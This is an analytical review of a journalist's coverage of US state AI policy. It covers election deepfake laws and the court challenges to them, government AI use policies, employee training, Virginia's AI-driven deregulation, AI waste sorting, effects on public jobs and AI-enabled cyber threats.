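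The rest of the article covers a report by the NewDEAL Forum, a center-left nonprofit that spreads policy ideas among state and local officials. NewDEAL wanted states to define AI clearly, cover all synthetic content, require labels on AI-generated campaign material, and let candidates get court orders against harmful fakes. It also advised officials to rehearse their response to a fake before election season. Its chief executive, Debbie Cox Bultan, told Teale that disclosure "just can't be the whole solution" and that laws needed "teeth".

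NewDEAL also wanted the laws to be targeted, so that nobody could use them against satire, and adaptable as the technology changed. These aims conflict somewhat with the others, because a law that covers all synthetic content and has strong penalties is more likely to apply to a joke or an ordinary attack ad. Cox Bultan recognized the constitutional risk, but she is the only person Teale quotes on how to write the laws. A free-speech lawyer could have explained where the limits were.

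The New Hampshire case is also a weak argument for new laws, because officials acted against the robocall while the state House was still working on its bill about AI in political ads. Courts will probably also accept rules against tricking people out of voting more readily than rules about how campaigns portray their opponents.

By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosure. Colorado and Utah may require an ad to identify who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it.

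Courts had permanently blocked the political deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Hawaii's law covered "materially deceptive" media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a judge struck it down in January 2026 after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged it. Teale's article had described this danger to satire. Minnesota's stricter ban survived an appeal the next month, but mainly because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

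The Montana ruling came on September 16, 2026. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices began to investigate. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, sued.

Judge Susan Watters found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint. The state therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Watters accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too broad, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her order protects only Bartel and his committee, so the state can still enforce the law against others.

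Montana's law should have been one of the safer ones from legal challenge. Its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, told the television station KTVQ that it "just requires disclosure", which was NewDEAL's main recommendation. Enforcement also helped the committee's case against the law. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that Watters relied on the complaints and the commissioner's actions in finding that Bartel had reason to fear prosecution. A law without the strong enforcement that Cox Bultan wanted might have stayed in force longer, though it would have deterred fewer people.

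Route Fifty ran a story about the ruling, but Teale almost certainly didn't write it. The Idaho State Journal ran a Daily Montanan article by Hansen under the same headline, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Teale had covered a similar legal problem in spring 2024, when he reported on Florida's ban on social media accounts for children under 14, which opponents said violated the First Amendment.

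### One sweeping law or several narrow ones

A sweeping law can protect people in situations that legislators haven't thought of. The 2024 Act would have applied the same duties to a new kind of software for screening tenants as to existing hiring software, without another bill. But a law that affects hospitals, banks, landlords and software companies gives them all a reason to oppose it, and in Colorado they could also concentrate on a single bill. Georgia and Illinois considered similar legislation but did not enact it, according to the University of Denver.

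Narrow laws have been easier to pass. Michigan had one on AI in political ads by the end of 2023, and most other states followed. But deepfakes may be an unusually easy subject, because legislators are also candidates and can imagine being the victim. Narrow laws also limit how much a state loses when a court intervenes. Hawaii lost one law in court and within months had passed another, which bans deepfakes in ads unless the person shown has consented. The disadvantage is that a law on campaign ads leaves other problems unaddressed, such as algorithms that reject tenants' applications.

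Deepfake laws are vulnerable because they restrict political speech, and a broad law that did the same would have the same problem, so the two cases don't show that courts prefer sweeping laws. A law on a narrow subject may still not be narrow enough for a judge. Montana's dealt only with elections and failed the test.

The states are mixing the approaches. Colorado now has separate laws on automated decisions, chatbots and election deepfakes. California was dealing with AI piecemeal when the Kiowa County Press compared the two states, although one of its legislators had a bill that closely resembled Colorado's Act. California has also written rules on automated decisions under its existing privacy law. These take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law but have "vastly different thresholds" for who must comply, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A company that operates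 in both states will have to check separately whether each set of rules applies to it, which is the complaint supporters of federal preemption make about state laws.

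## What has he reported about governments' own use of AI and its effect on public employees?

In seven confirmed articles from January 2024 to May 2026, Teale's sources mostly expect AI to change public employees' jobs rather than eliminate them. None of the articles reports that anyone has lost a job to AI. But officials in Oklahoma and Virginia, two states covered in them, have said they expect government to need fewer people.

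Of the topics Teale covers, state and local governments' own use of AI is the least exposed to federal preemption, since even the White House proposed exempting it.

### Chief AI officers

A chief AI officer coordinates how a government uses AI. In Route Fifty's *Still early days for state chief AI officers* (2025), Teale reported that Oklahoma had just given the job to Tai Phan, previously chief technology officer at the state's management agency. New York had appointed Shreya Amin that March. Texas moved a chief information security officer into the post, Georgia added it to an existing official's duties, and Vermont merged its AI and data teams under one leader. At least three of the five states gave the job to existing staff.

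Teale attributed the "somewhat slow" pace to caution. He contrasted it with President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, which required every federal agency to name a chief AI officer.

Teale's figures come from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey, which found that 55% of states had a task force or official responsible for AI's effect on the economy, and 36% had one for its effect on the workforce. These are not counts of chief AI officers, since a task force on the economy may have no say in what software the tax department buys. A more relevant finding is that 39% named the lack of a statewide strategy as the top internal barrier to adopting AI. Steven Mills of BCG told Teale that without a plan it is hard to get all the agencies to work in the same direction. That is plausible, though BCG has an interest in saying so because it sells advice on strategy.

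Kaye Sklar of the nonprofit Open Contracting Partnership thought the real test would be how well these officials buy, evaluate and manage AI tools. Teale does not report whether any of the five can block a purchase, which would have shown how much power the title gives them.

### What an AI use policy contains

In April 2024, Teale covered a city managers' conference in a Route Fifty article headlined "'Artificial intelligence is not innovation,' it's a tool". David Graham, chief innovation officer of Carlsbad, California, told the audience that a government without a policy on generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images) was "not missing out". He also warned against copying other cities' best practices, because cities differ widely in size and budget. Lori Freeman, who heads the national association of city and county health officials, similarly said that not all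 health departments could use the same tool.

Graham's advice not to hurry makes more sense for buying AI than for writing rules about it. Employees can use a free chatbot even if their city has no policy, in which case they decide for themselves what to paste into it. News From The States reported that 60% of respondents to a 2025 survey of Boston's staff said they used AI at least once a week.

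Teale's article mentions that Boston was one of the first cities to issue guidelines but does not describe them. Route Fifty's *Boston looks to boost employee productivity with generative AI guidance* (2023), which has no confirmed author, reported that the city wanted staff to "experiment responsibly". According to Cities Today, the suggested uses included drafting memos, preparing job descriptions and translating. Staff had to check the output, disclose their use of AI, and keep confidential information out of their prompts.

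San Francisco's rules are more specific. The guidelines that the City of San Francisco (2025) issued in July 2025 work like this:

- **Allowed:** Staff may use Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, for most tasks, along with other tools the city has vetted.
- **Forbidden:** They may not enter sensitive or city data into public chatbots, and they may not make deepfakes.
- **Reviewed:** They must check and edit whatever the AI produces, and they remain responsible for it.
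- **Disclosed:** They must say when AI contributed to public-facing or sensitive work.

A shorter version, the *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*, also requires staff to record the tools in a city inventory and notify anyone directly affected.

A parks employee could therefore ask Copilot to translate a notice about a closed swimming pool into Spanish, provided she checks the translation and discloses that she used AI. But she probably can't read Spanish, so she would need a colleague's help to check it. Requiring a person to review everything works best when that person could have done the task without AI.

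In May 2026 the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) told state employees to sign up for AI tools with their work email, run them on state-owned devices through a browser or cloud service, and get approval before downloading an AI application. A security office can check compliance with these rules more easily than it can tell whether somebody read a draft properly before sending it.

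### Training and new skills

Teale came close to giving his own opinion at the start of Route Fifty's *Government employees need hands-on, standardized AI training* (2024), where he wrote that training everyday employees was "perhaps a more pressing concern" than hiring a chief AI officer.

The article draws on listening sessions that InnovateUS, which trains public employees, held with more than 100 AI leaders. Most wanted a basic overview of AI in plain language, including shared definitions, because states and the federal government were using different terms. Several wanted employees to try the tools rather than sit through presentations. Koma Gandy of the training company Skillsoft recommended a "sandbox", a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. There, staff who administer benefits could see what AI does with their kind of work before it affected any resident. Bill Eggers of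 the consulting firm Deloitte suggested "reverse mentoring", in which younger or more confident employees teach their colleagues.

Three months earlier, in Route Fifty's *Employees need drastic reskilling to deal with generative AI’s data needs* (2024), Teale had covered the jobs that governments would need to fill or train people for. They included:

- data architects, who design how an organization stores and connects its data
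- business analysts, who work out what information a service needs
- specialists in AI ethics and bias
- staff to handle compliance with privacy laws.

Dean Johnson of Ensono, an IT services company, said ordinary employees would have to learn to match data to the services they run. Beth Noveck, then New Jersey's chief innovation officer, suggested employees experiment with tools like ChatGPT at home.

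John Matelski, the chief information officer of DeKalb County, Georgia, gave the best reason for caution. He said that being right 80% or 90% of the time might be good in basketball, but that in public services the remaining errors could be "really devastating and embarrassing". Teale then wrote, without attribution, that training systems and employees would be crucial in reducing bad information "to almost zero", but nothing in the article supports expecting that much from training.

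Training providers make much of the case for training in the two articles. Skillsoft appears in both, and InnovateUS held its sessions to plan a new online course. They may still be right, but neither article quotes an employee who has taken AI training or reports whether anyone worked better afterwards.

### Virginia's regulations

In July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered Virginia to use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to streamline its regulations. Vulcan Technologies, a startup that three Ivy League graduates had incorporated that April, had won the contract in May. Co-founder Tanner Jones told Teale that Vulcan had underbid Deloitte by a "factor of 10", according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). The price was $150,000 for three months, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025).

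The system works in four steps:

1. Vulcan collects Virginia's statutes, regulations and case law in one database, which software updates as the law changes.
2. AI agents compare each regulation with the statute behind it. They work out whether the statute itself requires the rule or leaves the decision to the agency.
3. The agents flag overlaps and discrepancies, such as an agency charging a $300 fine where the statute sets $200.
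4. Agencies receive the results and decide what to change.

The second step matters because an agency can drop a rule it chose to make, but needs the legislature's help to remove one that a statute requires. Reeve Bull, who ran Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management during the project, describes other uses of AI in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*. For example, Virginia compared its rules with other states' to find professions in which it required more training hours. Bull's office also tested AI that estimates a regulation's costs and benefits. A rough estimate took about 20 seconds, and a thorough one took 15 to 20 minutes. When the AI finds no source for a number, it supplies a guess and labels it as one. Bull accepts that agencies should not rely on these analyses alone.

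Virginia's headline numbers are weak evidence of what the AI achieved. Teale reported that the state had already cut or streamlined 26.8% of its regulatory requirements before the governor's order. Bull now puts the total at over 35%, and the savings at $1.4 billion a year, up from the $1.2 billion claimed before. The AI can therefore account for at most about eight percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because agencies could have found some of those cuts without AI, and Bull does not separate those from the cuts that depended on it.

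Counting requirements is also a poor way to measure reform. Nearly a quarter of the first 89,000 changes came from one set of rules on access to state highways, according to VPM News. Cary Coglianese, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's program on regulation, told the station that many of the deleted pages may be ones nobody reads anymore. Philip Agee of Virginia Tech wanted researchers to study buildings built under looser housing rules, which already allow steeper and narrower stairs.

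Teale's article explains the technology well, but Jones is the only person he interviewed for it. Jones said Vulcan's tool could get around "unelected bureaucrats". That term describes many of Route Fifty's readers, but the article doesn't include a response from any of them. Jones also claimed that the tool works "instantaneously", and an agency lawyer could have explained how long it takes to check the results.

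### Sorting waste in southeastern Virginia

The second Virginia project has clearer goals. The Southeastern Public Service Authority (SPSA) handles waste for 1.2 million people in eight cities and counties. Teale reported in Route Fifty's *Southeastern Virginia turns to AI to sort waste, recycling* (2025) that SPSA had signed a 20-year agreement with a subsidiary of AMP Robotics. AMP's system shreds bagged trash and spreads it on a conveyor belt, where cameras and AI identify each item and jets of air push it to the right place. AMP turns the organic waste into biochar, a charcoal-like material, according to Government Technology.

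SPSA's director, Dennis Bagley, estimated that the system would double the life of the landfill and guarantee that the region recycles 20% of its waste. Both claims follow from the contract, which requires AMP to keep half the waste it receives out of the landfill, 20% as recyclables and 30% as organics, according to Recycling Today. With half as much trash arriving, the remaining space would last about twice as long.

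The measured result in Teale's article comes from a pilot in Portsmouth that kept 50% to 60% of material out of the landfill, according to AMP's chief executive, Tim Stuart. The article gives no independent figure, although the region had just committed itself for two decades. The contract requires 50%, the bottom of Stuart's range, which leaves little margin. Still, SPSA can weigh what goes to the landfill and hold AMP to its promise, while Virginia's taxpayers have no comparable way to check the savings from deregulation.

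Bowden (2026), in *AMP Expands Its AI-Powered Sortation Capacity in Virginia*, reported that AMP had raised the Portsmouth plant's capacity to 108,000 tons a year by April 2026. That is roughly a quarter of the region's waste. Suffolk residents were due to start putting their recycling and trash in one bin on July 1, according to Kurrant's *Suffolk Drops Curbside Recycling as AI Sorting Takes Over*. The city's recycling rate will then depend almost entirely on how well AMP's machines work.

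### Will public employees lose their jobs?

Stuart told Teale that AI would take waste workers "out of harm's way", because sorting by hand exposes them to chemicals and sharp objects. Plants would rely more on systems engineers who adjust the machines. Perhaps few sorters in southeastern Virginia are at risk, since Stuart also said communities had mostly not paid people to pick through trash. The crews who collect recycling separately have more reason to worry if other cities follow Suffolk.

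Teale's article on Vulcan does not discuss staffing, but VPM News reported that Bull confirmed the AI work would shrink Virginia's workforce. He said people would still have to check that the technology reflected elected officials' goals, but "these teams can be much smaller".

Oklahoma's AI task force went further, projecting in its January 2024 report that AI could cut government's share of the state's workforce from 21% to about 13%, according to Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like* (2024). (The article, which has no confirmed author, says "population" instead of "workforce", presumably by mistake.) If total employment stayed the same, more than a third of government jobs would go. The projection relied on the example of Japanese factories in the 1980s, where one robot reportedly did the work of three people. That is weak evidence about office work, because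 a benefits clerk handles a much wider range of problems than a factory robot that repeats a few movements.

The task force expected chatbots to replace staffed call centers. Route Fifty reported at the end of 2024 that governments were still far behind health care and retail in using AI to answer the public's questions. The task force had also recommended a chief AI officer, and Teale covered Phan's appointment to that post. His article quotes Phan's promise to improve services but does not mention the job cuts.

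### AI-assisted hacking

AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was "strikingly capable" at finding such flaws. The next month, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security about the danger to states and localities. According to Teale's Route Fifty article, *‘No time to waste’ in prepping governments for AI cyber threats* (2026), Schumer warned that AI could be capable of hacking their critical infrastructure within a year. He wanted a national plan by July 1 that would help states and cities patch their systems and give them access to modern testing tools.

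Schumer cited estimates that models with this ability could be widely available within six to 12 months, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*. About one month later, in June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Schumer also objected that the federal government had stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about cyber threats. The center now relies on membership, but Teale does not report what membership costs.

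In spring 2024, Teale covered a federal warning that water systems and other utilities "often lack the resources" for rigorous cybersecurity. Warnings help only if someone has time to act on them, so an AI tool that finds 50 more flaws in a small town's water plant may just add to a list that its one technician was already behind on. CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* reports that the director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that AI had exposed long-standing weaknesses rather than created new ones.

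Like Schumer, AI and cybersecurity companies saw little time to prepare. In an August open letter, they warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell those defenses, but the federal official responsible for the problem agreed that governments were "buying time". Teale's article relies on Schumer's letter and statement and on earlier public remarks by Cairncross, and it quotes nobody from a state or local government.

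### What has changed since 2024

Teale's 2024 articles describe states and cities trying out AI while still arguing about definitions. Two years later, *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), from Code for America, a nonprofit that works on public services, found that most states were still at an early stage. Some were writing rules and others were running pilots. A few had begun to expand their use of AI, and very few had made it part of their core operations and measured the results robustly. Speakers at a conference that year held by Google, which sells AI to governments, were more upbeat, telling Route Fifty that the move from pilots to implementation had sped up. Both accounts can be true, since progress can be fast from a low starting point.

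The gains governments report from AI are useful but much smaller than some early predictions. Teale's April 2024 article on training cited a Deloitte estimate that generative AI, together with other reforms, could raise productivity tenfold. Employees in a Pennsylvania pilot estimated that they saved about 95 minutes on each day they used ChatGPT, according to StateScoop. In an eight-hour day, that would let someone do about a quarter more work. Governor Josh Shapiro described the saving as eight hours a week, which is right only for people who used ChatGPT every working day.

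The number of employees with access to AI has grown much faster than the evidence about its effects. New York is expanding an AI assistant from a pilot with 1,200 employees to its whole workforce of more than 100,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*. The state calls the assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini, a training tool, but employees in the pilot also used it for agency work. New York describes it as secure, but its public announcements don't link to any terms limiting what Google may do with the text employees enter. Even an employee who checks every draft and discloses every use, as a policy like San Francisco's requires, might not know what happens to the resident information she enters.
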